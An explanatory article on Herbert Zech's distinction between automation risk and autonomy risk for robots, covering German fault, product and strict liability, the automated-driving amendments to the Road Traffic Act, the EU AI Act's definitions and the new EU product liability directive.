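# Herbert Zech on automation risks and autonomy risks in civil liability

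## What are automation risk and autonomy risk?

Automation risk and autonomy risk are two kinds of danger from machines that work without human help. Automation risk comes from machines that follow fixed rules, so people can predict their normal behaviour. Machines that change their own rules create autonomy risk, because nobody can fully predict what they will do. The German jurist Herbert Zech, then a professor at the University of Basel, drew the distinction in a chapter on civil liability for robots in Gless and Seelmann (2016), *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* ("Intelligent Agents and the Law").

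The chapter is about who pays when a robot injures somebody or breaks something. Zech answers under German law as it stood in 2016, first for robots that are merely automated and then for autonomous ones, and ends with options for new legislation. He distinguishes manufacturers, who make robots and place them on the market, from operators, who run a robot and decide on its use (the keeper of a car, a company with a fleet), and users, who merely use one. For most of the chapter he treats operators and users together and separates businesses from consumers instead. He mentions criminal law only in passing and barely discusses machine consciousness.

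### The legal basics

German liability law starts from fault. Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB), people who culpably injure someone or damage someone's property must pay for the harm. For example, if a warehouse robot breaks a visitor's leg, the company must pay if it skipped the robot's maintenance, but not if it did everything properly. People usually bear their own purely financial losses.

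Fault here means breaching a duty of care (*Verkehrspflicht*), the duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. For instance, a firm must keep passers-by out of reach of its robot arm. Courts decide what the duty requires by weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and Zech notes that they demand more when lives are at stake and potential victims can do little to protect themselves.

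Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, meaning one less safe than people may legitimately expect. If a child lifts a robot mower and is hurt because the blade keeps spinning, the maker pays. The defect may lie in the design, in the production of the individual item or in the instructions. The German Product Liability Act does not mention fault, but Zech still counts it as liability for a breach of duty, because a product is defective only if the maker fell short of a standard. According to Zech, the Act also exempts development risks, which are dangers that no one could have detected with the science and technology available when the product went on the market.

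Strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), by contrast, attaches to a permitted but risky activity even if everybody met every duty. For example, the keeper of a car pays when the brakes fail without warning and through nobody's fault. As Christian Armbrüster explains in the same volume, only force majeure frees the keeper from liability, and compulsory insurance prevents the damages from ruining anyone financially.

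German courts impose strict liability only where a statute provides for it, and in 2016 no statute did so for robots in general. Self-driving cars came under the strict liability rule for car keepers and drones under the one in aviation law, but Parliament had written neither rule with automation or autonomy in mind. Liability for most robots therefore rested on fault or a defect. Both depend heavily on what a careful person could have foreseen and prevented, so it matters a great deal how predictable a robot is.

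### Automation risk

Zech's chapter defines robotics as the combination of sensors, computer control and actuators, which are the components that move and exert force. None of these is new, but together they create a danger that ordinary software seldom poses, because a software fault can injure someone directly, for example by making a robot swing its arm. His example is the Therac-25, a medical radiation machine whose faulty control harmed patients in the 1980s. He remarks that the case drew attention mostly from specialists, while the debate over self-driving cars has made the same danger obvious to everyone.

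Automation means that a process runs without human help. It can be partial, high or full, and with full automation the user only decides to use the machine. Zech insists that automation alone does not make a machine unpredictable, at least as long as it runs without a fault. James Watt's steam engines already regulated their own speed mechanically, but today's computing power lets machines take over jobs as complicated as driving.

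Zech then sorts the hazards of such machines into three groups. One is complexity risk, the chance that complicated software, or sometimes hardware, malfunctions. Engineers have known about this risk since the 1970s and 1980s, and Zech thinks it is, if anything, shrinking, although control systems keep growing. Engineers were long reluctant to use software in safety-critical controls, such as those of nuclear power plants, but he thinks that reluctance is fading.

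Mobility is a newer concern. A robot bolted to a factory floor can hurt only people who come near it, but better batteries and more efficient electronics now let robots move through public spaces, among people who have no training in how to deal with them. Zech finds a precedent in German genetic engineering law, which has separate rules for work in closed facilities, trial releases and sale, though he notes that modified organisms can reproduce and robots cannot yet. The distinction between closed and open spaces does not match the one between consumers and businesses. For example, a consumer's cleaning robot works inside a flat, while a business's delivery drone operates in public space. A robot mower may be in a closed or an open space, depending on whether the lawn is fenced.

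Networking, finally, means that a robot acts partly on data from other robots of the same make, other companies' systems or public authorities. If wrong data from outside lead to a collision, a court may never find out exactly how the collision happened.

Networking does not fit neatly in this group. Someone who knows the inputs to a robot with fixed rules can predict its behavior, but nobody knows those inputs once hundreds of other machines supply them. Zech seems to have reached a similar view four years later. In *Risiken digitaler Systeme* ("Risks of Digital Systems"), a paper for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Zech (2020) treated networking as a separate risk from robotics and learning, and expected it to cause the most difficulty for liability law. Liability law depends on identifying the contributions of particular people, and with networked machines there may be too many contributors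 to do this.

### Autonomy risk

In his 2016 chapter, Zech describes an autonomous system as one that can change its behaviour without an immediate prompt from outside. He infers that such systems therefore themselves change the rules, or algorithms, that underlie their behaviour.

The second formula does not follow from the first. A heating system with a timer changes its behaviour at six in the morning without any prompt, but its rules stay the same. Zech took the first formula from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, two writers on the ethics of artificial agents. They list adaptability as a separate property from autonomy, and Zech's own second formula looks more like adaptability. He relies on the second formula later in the chapter, where he treats autonomy as legally relevant once machines alter their own algorithms.

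Zech's borderline case is a navigation device that picks another route without anyone's approval when a traffic report comes in. He accepts that this is autonomous to some degree, but points out that the algorithm that computes the route does not change. Strictly speaking, the device meets neither of his formulas, since the traffic report is a prompt from outside. It falls on the automation side because anyone with the map, the report and the algorithm could work out the new route in advance.

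So autonomy comes in degrees, as automation does. Zech nevertheless sees a difference in kind between highly autonomous systems and the automatic controls of the past, and he reports that there seems to be agreement on this. His reason is that an automatic control can do only what its designers knew how to make it do. A highly autonomous system by definition does not depend on their knowledge, so it can handle complicated tasks that no designer foresaw. But if no designer foresaw the task, no designer foresaw the machine's response to it either. The usefulness and the unpredictability come from the same place, and a manufacturer cannot keep the first and engineer away the second. (For Zech this makes selling or using such a robot a breach of duty in principle, a conclusion with exceptions of its own.)

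In his 2020 paper, Zech notes that chess has around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, more than there are atoms in the universe, so no program can calculate them all. Nobody can even estimate how many situations a robot might meet in daily life, so programmers cannot write a complete set of instructions for a humanoid robot or a self-driving car.

Chess also shows that the argument proves a little less than Zech wants. A classical chess program follows fixed rules that people wrote. Its programmers cannot forecast individual moves, but they know how the program chooses them and can read the code to check. If there is a difference in kind, it probably depends more on whether any person knows the rules than on whether anyone can forecast the result.

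In 2016 Zech distinguished three kinds of robots: classical robots, which industry already used; highly and fully automated mobile robots, which were about to spread; and autonomous robots, which he expected one to two decades later, citing a 2012 text by the philosopher Klaus Mainzer. Robots at the time did gather large amounts of data, but the data was usually analysed centrally, and their behaviour changed only through software updates that a person, mostly at the manufacturer, had checked and released. In 2020 Zech reported that learning systems had reached everyday life in speech recognition and machine translation but were not yet widely used in robots. Autonomy risk thus arrived first in software without moving parts. According to Zech, such software can cause bodily injury only indirectly, when a person acts on its output.

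### From autonomy to the ability to learn

The word "autonomy" was causing confusion by then. German speakers say "autonomous driving" when they mean full automation. A 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control. In the 2016 chapter's terms, a driverless car with fixed software carries only automation risk, even if it is marketed as autonomous.

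Zech's 2020 paper therefore recasts autonomy as the ability to learn. People train these systems instead of programming them, and the systems use data to derive or modify their rules for processing information. This fits the definition in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. Autonomy is thus a matter of degree. The more a system has learned for itself, and the more freely it finds its own solutions or even its own goals, the less control anyone has over it.

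Zech also considers a stricter sense of "autonomy". Perhaps the word should apply only to some spontaneous effect in a complex system that remains after programmers and trainers have exerted their influence. Programmers decide which parts of the system can learn, and they can set limits, although limits that hold with mathematical certainty are hard to build. Trainers choose the data and the method. Zech considers the stricter sense unimportant for liability, because he wants to know which people could influence the behaviour, and how much.

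Zech therefore separates predicting a system's behaviour from explaining it afterwards, which the 2016 chapter treated together as unpredictability. How much someone can predict depends on their role. The programmer knows less than a programmer of classical software would, the trainer may know a good deal, and the buyer usually knows nothing. The buyer's ignorance hardly matters for explanation, because a court can appoint an expert, as it does when a driver does not understand a car engine. The problem is more serious when the expert cannot explain the behaviour either. Explaining what a system learned may require a record of its training data, which can become too large to store if the system constantly receives sensor readings. Researchers have methods for making trained networks more intelligible, such as maps of the image regions that mattered most, but Zech expects these methods to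 identify only probable causes.

The separation is a clear improvement because a machine's behavior can be unexpected when it happens and still be easy to explain afterward. A claimant who has to prove a defect cares mostly about whether the behavior can be explained.

### Models that have stopped learning

According to Zech, manufacturers can also "freeze" a system after a training phase, so that it stops learning, and copy the result onto any number of similar machines. He observes that freezing gives manufacturers or operators more control, and that a system's predictability depends partly on whether it still learns once it is on the market. He does not say whether a frozen system falls under automation risk or autonomy risk.

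A neural network whose rules no longer change fits neither category under the 2016 definitions. It is not autonomous, because its rules are fixed, and it is not merely automated, because people cannot reliably predict its normal behaviour. Its rules exist only implicitly, in the strengths of many connections, so an engineer cannot read them as one reads program code. Zech points out that such a network gives exactly the same output for exactly the same input. But this makes its behaviour predictable only for inputs that somebody has already tried, and a machine on a public street will encounter others. He adds that even a fixed program can act in unforeseen ways when it runs repeatedly on its own results, since tiny differences at the start may grow into large ones. In 2020 he regarded this kind of chaotic behaviour as remote from practice, but even without it, a fixed network can behave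 unexpectedly when it receives an unfamiliar input.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 handles the case more neatly, but uses different terms. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and that infers from its input how to generate outputs. According to Recital 12, autonomy means some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness means self-learning that lets the system change while in use. The Act's "autonomy" is close to what Zech calls automation, and its "adaptiveness" is close to what he called autonomy in 2016, so readers comparing the two could easily confuse the terms.

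| Property | Zech's chapter | Zech's 2020 paper | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without human help | Automation | Automation | Autonomy |
| Derived its rules from data | No separate term | Ability to learn | Part of "inference" |
| Changes its rules during use | Autonomy | Ability to learn, still active on the market | Adaptiveness |

The European Commission first published its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 6 February 2025, as Agence Europe reported, and the final text is dated 29 July. The guidelines divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and place inference, in the sense of deriving how to produce outputs, in the building phase. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". A frozen model therefore counts as an AI system, because it derived its rules during the building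 phase and need not learn anything afterwards.

The threshold for autonomy is low. A system that waits for a person to type something in still qualifies, provided that nobody specifies the output exactly, and CEDPO's *How to define an AI System under the AI Act* gives ChatGPT as an example. A robot that runs purely on rules written by people may also meet this threshold, but it falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system because it does not infer. Inference does not require learning, since the European Commission includes expert systems that reason from knowledge encoded by specialists. However, the Commission's guidelines exclude some learned models that do simple or long-established jobs, such as allocating bandwidth on satellites. These exclusions make sense for settling which systems the Act covers, but they help little in deciding who should pay for an accident.

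A frozen model, which stops learning before it is sold, resembles both of Zech's types. As with an ordinary automated machine, the manufacturer can test exactly what customers will receive, and nothing that happens in a customer's home will alter its rules. But the manufacturer could not have worked out from the code what the model would do in a situation that the tests left out, and in this respect it is like a robot that keeps learning. If it must carry one of the two labels, autonomy risk seems the better fit, because Zech set that risk apart for its unpredictability. Freezing mainly changes who had influence over the behaviour. The operator may have helped to train a robot that goes on learning after the sale, whereas only the people who built and trained a frozen model influenced what it does.

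## Who is liable when an automated robot causes harm?

According to Zech, if a robot carries only automation risk, so that people can predict how it normally behaves, usually nobody is liable as long as everybody was careful. Manufacturers are allowed to sell such robots and customers are allowed to use them, and an injured person has to find someone who breached a duty. The main exception in 2016 was the car, whose keeper is liable even without a breach.

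### Grading the risk

More dangerous machines require more precautions, so Zech lists four criteria for grading the risk of an individual robot or a type of robot. He intends them to help courts define duties of care under existing law, and to help Parliament if it ever writes special rules.

One criterion is the degree of automation, which affects whether a person can still step in. Zech does not count partly automated machines as robots, such as the cars with driver assistance that were already on the road in 2016. Another criterion is size and power. Small robots exert less force and are usually less dangerous, and German aviation rules at the time let people fly drones of up to five kilograms without a permit. But a small device may still be dangerous if it releases a lot of energy, as weapons do.

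The last two criteria are mobility and the user's expertise. Businesses usually have more expertise than consumers, but the law can also require it of consumers, as it does with driving licences.

Zech does not say how much weight each criterion has, and the criteria can conflict. A robot mower, for example, is small and slow, but it has a blade, its owner has no training, and the garden may have no fence. Automation and expertise are also linked, because the more a manufacturer automates a machine, the less its users need to know or do, and the less expertise its buyers are likely to have.

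### Manufacturers

Manufacturers are liable under section 823(1) BGB or the Product Liability Act only if they breach a duty, and Zech argues that selling an automated machine is not in itself a breach. Carmakers may sell ordinary cars, although everyone knows some of them will kill people, because the law tolerates this risk for the sake of the cars' usefulness. If automated control reduces the number of accidents, the law should judge an automated car more favourably than an ordinary one.

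Zech applies the same reasoning to "deadly algorithms", programs that might have to choose whom a car hits when it cannot avoid everyone. He thinks the debate about them matters little for civil liability. By putting a product on the market, the manufacturer causes harm only indirectly, so it is liable only if it breached a duty. The car's user causes the injury more directly but has not been careless. So if the program lowers a risk that the law already accepts, the manufacturer may sell it, even though lives are at stake. Zech adds that Parliament could regulate such programs, and that the constitution might require it to. A manufacturer who followed those rules would not be liable.

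This argument supports selling automated cars in general, but it does not show that a particular model is free of defects. A court could find a car's design defective even if the car causes half as many accidents as human drivers do, for example because it overlooks cyclists at dusk and competitors solved that problem cheaply years ago. The argument is also weaker for robots that replace nothing dangerous. A delivery robot that replaces a postman on foot, rather than a van, probably adds to the risk on the pavement.

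As with any other product, the manufacturer of a robot must monitor it after the sale and, where needed, warn customers or recall it. For robots, Zech adds a duty to supply software updates that are necessary and reasonable. This duty could become quite demanding, since an update often costs far less than a recall and the manufacturer will find it hard to argue that fixing a known fault was unreasonable.

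German lawyers long disputed whether software counts as a product. According to *Autonomes Fahren* ("Autonomous Driving"), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a new EU directive settles the dispute by expressly including software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Others on the supply side seldom have to pay damages. People who only develop a technology are usually not liable for its risks, and dealers are mostly liable only to their customers, under the contract of sale.

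### Businesses and consumers

Businesses that run robots owe more care than consumers do, because they have better means of preventing accidents. Even a robot behind a fence endangers employees, so Zech sees this duty of care largely as a matter of workplace safety. Accidents with the first industrial robots led to precise standards of conduct. Technical standards do not bind the courts, but judges give them great weight when deciding what care a business should have taken.

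The demands are highest in public spaces, but Zech warns that courts should not set them so high that they block a useful development. A business that trains its staff, maintains its robots and installs the updates is not liable, but it probably is liable if it fails to install an update that would have stopped a robot from running into people.

Zech expects consumers to be held to a low standard and to be liable mainly for lapses specific to robots, such as ignoring an update that the manufacturer offers. He argues for this partly on policy grounds, because consumers will not use robots widely unless their duties are clear and modest. That may well be true, but leniency towards buyers does not help a neighbour whom the robot injures.

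### The robot as an employee

Some legal scholars have suggested treating a robot like an employee. Under section 831 BGB, a business is liable for harm that its workers unlawfully cause on the job, unless it proves that it took proper care, for example in choosing and supervising them. Zech thinks courts could extend this rule to robots even though robots are not legal persons. The business is liable for its own presumed carelessness, so it doesn't matter whether a robot can be at fault.

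Zech concludes that the extension would change nothing. The law only presumes that the business was careless, and a business that used an automated robot properly can normally disprove this. It then pays nothing, just as under section 823(1).

This is right for well-organised businesses, but the burden of proof makes a difference. Under section 823(1), the victim generally has to prove that the business was careless, whereas under section 831 the business has to prove that it was careful. A company with complete maintenance records wins either way, but one that did everything properly and kept no records might win under section 823(1) and lose under section 831.

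### One accident, two machines

Suppose a company's delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian on the pavement and breaks her hip. The manufacturer designed and built the robot properly, the company maintained it and installed every update, and the pedestrian did nothing careless.

Under the law as of 2016, the injured woman gets no damages. The company is not liable under section 823(1) because it breached no duty, or under section 831 because it can prove that it took care. The manufacturer is not liable because the robot has no defect. Only strict liability remains, and Zech finds no such rule for robots.

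The German Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909)) defines a motor vehicle as any land vehicle that moves by machine power and does not run on rails. A delivery robot seems to fit this definition. But section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour on level ground, so the keeper of a robot that slow is not liable under the Act.

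Suppose a self-driving car hits the same pedestrian, and everybody was just as careful. Under section 7 StVG, the keeper must pay when the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. According to the parliamentary research service, the keeper cannot normally escape liability by blaming a technical defect or an error in the car's automation, because these belong to the risk of running the car and do not count as force majeure. The pedestrian can claim for her treatment, lost earnings and pain, and can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. If she had been careless, she would get less.

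The injury and the care taken are the same in both cases. The pedestrian gets money in one of them only because Parliament made a strict rule for motor vehicles and left out the slow ones. (Zech later uses the keeper's liability as a model for robots in general.)

The delivery robot's legal position has changed since 2016. The exemption for slow vehicles no longer covers a vehicle with an "autonomous driving function" under section 1d, which Parliament added in 2021, while it is driving autonomously. If the delivery robot has the equipment the Act requires of such vehicles and operates in a defined area of public road space, its keeper is now liable, just as the keeper of a car is.

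Many robots remain outside this rule. A robot that carries meals along a hospital corridor is not in public road space, so a visitor it knocks over still gets nothing if everyone was careful. A pavement robot without the required equipment also seems to fall under the old exemption, although a company that runs one in public without permission will struggle to show that it took proper care.

### What Parliament did about cars

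Zech expected Parliament to regulate robots in road traffic first. He knew that the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, planned to make clear that drivers who use an autopilot properly do not breach their duty of care. He was right, and Parliament acted within a year.

The amendment of June 2017 covers cars that can drive themselves in certain situations but need a person to take over at short notice. Engineers call this Level 3, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Under section 1a, people may use the function for its intended purpose, and whoever switches it on is still legally the driver. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. The driver must take over when the system signals them to, and also when obvious circumstances show that the function is no longer suitable.

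This gives drivers less protection than Dobrindt's announcement suggested. The law presumes that a driver was at fault for an accident unless the driver proves otherwise. A driver who was reading email can now cite section 1b, but the victim's lawyer will ask whether the problem was obvious. The car therefore has to record its position, the periods when the system was driving and any requests for the driver to take over.

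In 2021 Parliament went further and allowed driverless cars, roughly Level 4, in approved operating areas. A person called the technical supervisor can switch the car off from outside and approve manoeuvres the car proposes, but does not have to watch it all the time. The law does not presume that the supervisor is at fault, so a victim must prove that the supervisor neglected their duties.

The keeper must maintain the systems and make sure somebody does the supervisor's job. The manufacturer must assess the risks, secure the car against attacks and offer training. In its bill to the Bundestag, the German government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such cars in the foreseeable future. For now, the keepers are therefore likely to be businesses, which Zech also thought better placed to control and insure the risk.

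The 2021 rules also deal with the programs that choose whom a car hits, as Zech had suggested. The car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them based on personal characteristics. Zech wanted such safety rules to bind the civil courts too, so that a manufacturer who follows them cannot be in breach of duty. Gerhard Wagner, who wrote a leading commentary on this part of the Civil Code, disagrees, so following the rules may not protect a manufacturer completely.

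The Act's vocabulary only partly matches Zech's. In the earlier edition from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the Level 3 rules cover "highly or fully automated" driving, which matches his terms. A 2026 amendment shortened this to "automated". But "autonomous" in the Act means only that the car needs no driver, whether or not its software changes its own rules. Whether the software does so also makes no difference to the keeper's liability under section 7.

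Parliament mainly raised the limits on that liability and otherwise left it almost unchanged. Under section 12, a keeper normally pays at most five million euros for all the people killed or injured in one accident. The limit is ten million if an automated or autonomous driving function caused the harm. The limit for property damage also doubles in that case, from one million to two million.

The research service explains the higher liability limits by the greater risk of system failures, which seems at odds with the hope that automated cars will cause fewer accidents. A better reason may be that automation can deprive the victim of a second claim. The victim of a careless human driver can also sue the driver under the Civil Code, where no limit applies, but if software was driving and nobody was careless, the victim may have only the limited claim against the keeper.

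The keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The research service reports that this often fails, because software defects are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. For driverless cars, section 1g now entitles third parties to obtain stored data from the keeper if they need it to pursue or defend a claim. That should help, but someone still has to work out from the data what went wrong.

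The rules have applied to few cars so far. When the government reviewed the 2017 amendment, it told the Bundestag that no car with such a function was yet registered in Germany and that it knew of no manufacturer that had applied for type approval. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later obtained approval for Level 3 systems, which worked at up to 95 and 60 kilometres an hour respectively and cost buyers about 6,000 euros extra. In early 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping the systems, citing high costs and weak demand.

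On 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Many cities were testing driverless public transport, for which the authority can issue separate test permits. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were planning to launch robotaxis in Germany that year. The current Road Traffic Act makes such launches somewhat easier because it accepts EU type approval in place of the German permit. As of May, however, the EU approved such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 a year.

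## Is it a breach of duty to sell or use an autonomous robot?

In his 2016 chapter, *Zivilrechtliche Haftung für den Einsatz von Robotern*, Zech argues that, in principle, selling an autonomous robot is a breach of duty and using one is negligent. A company may sell an automated robot unless it is defective. Zech considers an autonomous robot, which changes the rules behind its own behaviour, defective from the start because nobody can predict what it will do. He allows several exceptions, and he bases this position on how little anyone knew about such machines in 2016.

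### Unpredictability as a design defect

Zech thinks anyone can recognise an autonomy risk by quickly establishing whether a machine alters its own algorithms. But nobody can say how likely a particular model is to hurt someone, or how badly. People have a fair idea of what a dog might do because they have kept dogs for thousands of years, but they have no such experience with learning robots. Experiments could fill part of the gap, but in his view the knowledge available in 2016 was certainly not enough.

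Zech concludes that there is a strong case for treating autonomous robots as defective in design. Suppose a household robot learns to clear the table and spills a pan of hot oil on a toddler. On this view, the parents' lawyer would have to show only that the robot's learned behaviour caused the burn, not what went wrong in its learning. The defect is that the manufacturer sold a robot that could learn unchecked in a family kitchen.

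The exceptions depend on whether somebody can contain the risk. A manufacturer may sell an autonomous robot for use in a securely enclosed space, or to users with enough expertise to step in when it behaves oddly. A business may run one if it fences the robot in or watches it continuously. A learning robot arm may therefore operate in a cage in a factory but not in a kitchen. At the time, Zech could hardly imagine a lawful sale to consumers.

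The exception for continuous supervision is odd, since a robot that someone has to watch all day saves little labour. It makes most sense for tests, which Zech wanted to keep lawful as long as companies secured them properly. Nobody can make the machines safer without tests. For everyday use, however, he saw no need strong enough to outweigh the unknown risks.

### The development-risk argument

A manufacturer might reply that it could not have known. The Product Liability Act exempts development risks, and what a robot teaches itself after the sale looks like a perfect example of something nobody could have detected beforehand. Zech denies manufacturers this defence, and his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

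1. The defence exists because it is unreasonable to expect anyone to prevent the undetectable. A manufacturer who cannot know more than the consumer should not have to pay.
2. It therefore depends on whether anyone could have detected the defect when the product went on the market.
3. The defect in an autonomous robot is its unpredictability, and every manufacturer knows that a machine that rewrites its own rules may do unexpected things.
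4. Only the particular course of harm was unforeseeable (the pan, the toddler), and the defence does not cover that.

He borrows a word for such cases from a lecture by the lawyer Astrid Auer-Reinsdorff, who called them *Anlernfehler*, roughly "training errors".

The argument depends mostly on the third step. If a court described the defect more narrowly, as a tendency to carry hot pans past children, perhaps no test could have revealed it. A broad enough description would defeat the defence for almost any new product. For example, the maker of a new adhesive knows that new chemicals sometimes turn out to be toxic, yet the defence exists to protect such makers.

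The best reason to treat a learning robot differently from a toxic adhesive is probably that the robot's maker builds in the unpredictability on purpose and sells it as a feature, whereas nobody wants an adhesive to be toxic. This is a good reason, but it applies only while autonomy itself counts as the defect. If Parliament declared autonomous robots acceptable, a victim would have to point to a more specific fault, and the manufacturer could again argue that nobody could have detected it.

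### Is every learning product defective?

Taken literally, the default rules out many harmless machines. A thermostat that learns when its owners get up changes its own rules, and so does a small vacuum cleaner that works out its own routine. Most of these machines fall under the exceptions. The vacuum cleaner stays inside the flat, and Zech also takes size and power into account, as he does with automated robots. In practice, then, the default mainly requires the maker of a learning machine to have a good reason for thinking it safe enough.

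Learning machines that are safer than whatever they replace are a harder case. Zech counts a fall in accidents in favour of an automated car, so he needs a reason not to do the same for a car that kept learning after the sale and killed half as many people as human drivers do. His reason has to be that nobody can yet estimate the risk of autonomous machines, so it can't be compared with the risk of human drivers.

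That was reasonable in 2016, but it confuses predicting individual accidents with predicting how often accidents happen. Insurers cannot say which of their customers will crash next year, but they can estimate fairly well how many will. Once a fleet of learning cars has driven enough kilometres, its accident rate may be just as well known, even if no engineer can forecast what a particular car will do at a particular junction. The rate could change when the cars learn something new, so somebody has to keep measuring it. The default therefore ought to weaken as evidence accumulates, and Zech leaves room for this by limiting his claim to the knowledge of the time.

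### Comparing the robot with people and with other robots

Gerhard Wagner and others have proposed judging a system by its average performance. A court would ask how often the software causes accidents overall, and a single terrible crash would not prove a defect. The court could compare the software with human drivers or with competing software.

Neither benchmark works well alone. Comparing cars only with human drivers sets the standard too low, as the car that overlooks cyclists at dusk shows. Requiring them to match the best competitor would be too strict, because every car except the safest would then be defective. The German federal government's bill for a new Product Liability Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), addresses this problem by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or will exist.

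Mayrhofer argues in *Product Liability in the Age of AI* that software often cannot even be compared with a person, because the two fail in different ways. An autonomous car may do better in ordinary traffic but worse in a strange situation where human intuition would help. AI systems also differ a lot from each other. Large language models, for example, each have their own strengths and weaknesses. Courts could look at technical standards, but these are rare for AI. They could also ask whether an extra precaution would have been worth its cost, but with a learning system it is difficult to establish whether other training data would have prevented the accident.

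Mayrhofer and Zech agree that a manufacturer loses some control over a machine that learns. Zech thinks this loss of control makes the product defective. Mayrhofer disagrees, because a defect usually implies that the manufacturer could have controlled the risk. In her view, a learning machine will often be dangerous without being defective, and she would cover such cases with strict liability for particularly dangerous products.

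Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of "defect" better. His reading lets the toddler's parents recover compensation under the law as it stood, but it requires treating a machine as defective for working as its designers intended.

The source of a failure also matters. If a worker mounts a sensor crookedly, that robot is defective no matter how well the model performs on average. Average performance is more useful for judging behaviour that every copy shares, or how the robots learn. If the owner taught the robot to race down the hallway, the owner should bear at least part of the blame, unless the manufacturer could have foreseen this and cheaply blocked it.

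### Robots as children and as animals

Learning robots have something in common with living things, so lawyers have looked at the rules for living things. Comparing robots to employees does not help victims much either, because a user can normally prove that they took care if the law permits the robot.

Children are a closer match to robots, because they also have to learn how to behave. Under section 832 BGB, parents must pay for harm that their child unlawfully causes unless they prove that they supervised the child properly. Zech thinks the comparison is worth considering, but it leads to the same result, since the robot's owner could also avoid liability by proving proper supervision.

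The rule is also lenient in a way that suits children better than robots. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice decided that the parents of a normally developed 13-year-old who had shared music files illegally had met their duty by forbidding it, and did not have to check the computer without a specific reason. The Civil Code requires parents to take account of a child's growing need for independence. Zech doubts that the public has a similar interest in robots' learning. If courts applied the rule to robots, they should probably leave out this leniency.

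Treating autonomous robots like animals would change more. Under section 833 BGB, the keeper of a pet is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. The rule exists because animals are unpredictable, and Zech accepts that autonomous robots resemble them in this respect. He still doubts that the rule fits robots. German courts refuse to extend strict liability by analogy, so the resemblance may be a better argument for a new statute than for applying section 833 to robots.

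Zech's more substantial doubt about treating robot users like animal keepers is that users have less control. The law makes the keeper liable because the keeper is closest to the animal and can influence it best. A robot's user, especially a consumer, decides whether to use the robot but can do little else about what it learns. Only the manufacturer can try to steer and limit its learning through programming. Zech therefore classes autonomy risk as a typical risk of technical products.

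This seems right for most consumers, but less so for those whose robot learns mainly from their corrections. Section 833 is also an awkward model because the keeper of a working animal, such as a farmer's cow, can avoid liability by proving that they took care. Applied to robots, this rule would make a family liable without fault but excuse a careful delivery company, although the company can control and insure the risk much better.

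### Changes only through checked updates

Zech considers it a political decision whether autonomous robots may leave protected spaces. If Parliament wants to allow this, it has to provide by statute that autonomous behaviour is not a defect as long as the robot meets the state of the art, which technical standards would define. He concedes to the legal scholar Malte-Christian Gruber that such standards ensure safety less reliably for autonomous machines than for conventional ones. He also doubts that such a statute would be constitutional without extensive restrictions, because the state has a duty to protect people.

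As a simpler interim rule, Zech suggests that Parliament could ban the sale of autonomous systems, while still allowing testing, and require manufacturers to let a robot's behaviour change only through updates that people have checked. Most manufacturers already worked this way in 2016, so the rule would have placed little burden on the industry.

The rule also strengthens his claim about design defects. Courts more readily find a design defective if a safer one was available at a reasonable price, and a robot with checked updates is a safer design. A manufacturer who lets its robots change their own programming in customers' homes would have to explain why it did not choose that design.

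How much the rule achieves depends on what the check involves. For a neural network, whose rules engineers cannot read, "checked by people" may mean only that somebody looked at the test results and signed a form. Zech wants the rule to last until the risks of autonomous robots can be assessed well enough, but does not say how to tell when that point has been reached.

If it is lawful to sell a learning robot, the manufacturer's duty to monitor its products includes monitoring what the robots learn. A manufacturer that notices dangerous learned behavior and responds with a warning or a recall is not liable.

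### The new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the Bundestag scheduled its vote on Germany's implementing law for 8 October 2026. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that month and that the new rules apply from 9 December. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that they cover only products that reach the market or go into service after that date, so a robot sold in 2025 stays under the old Act.

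The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, regardless of how the customer gets it. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

The lawmakers did not adopt Zech's default on learning. Under section 7 of the Bundesregierung's bill, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after the sale affects it. They weigh this alongside other circumstances, such as foreseeable use and cybersecurity, and it does not by itself make a product defective. The directive's preamble is closer to Zech's position. According to the preamble, people may expect manufacturers to design software so that it does not behave dangerously, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and a court still has to find a defect.

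The bigger change concerns when the defect arises. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, and this defence seems to cover misbehaviour that a robot learns later. But under sections 8 and 9 of the bill, the defence fails if the manufacturer kept control of the product and the defect comes from software, a connected digital service or a missing safety update. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does, so it cannot keep the defence by leaving the robot to learn on its own.

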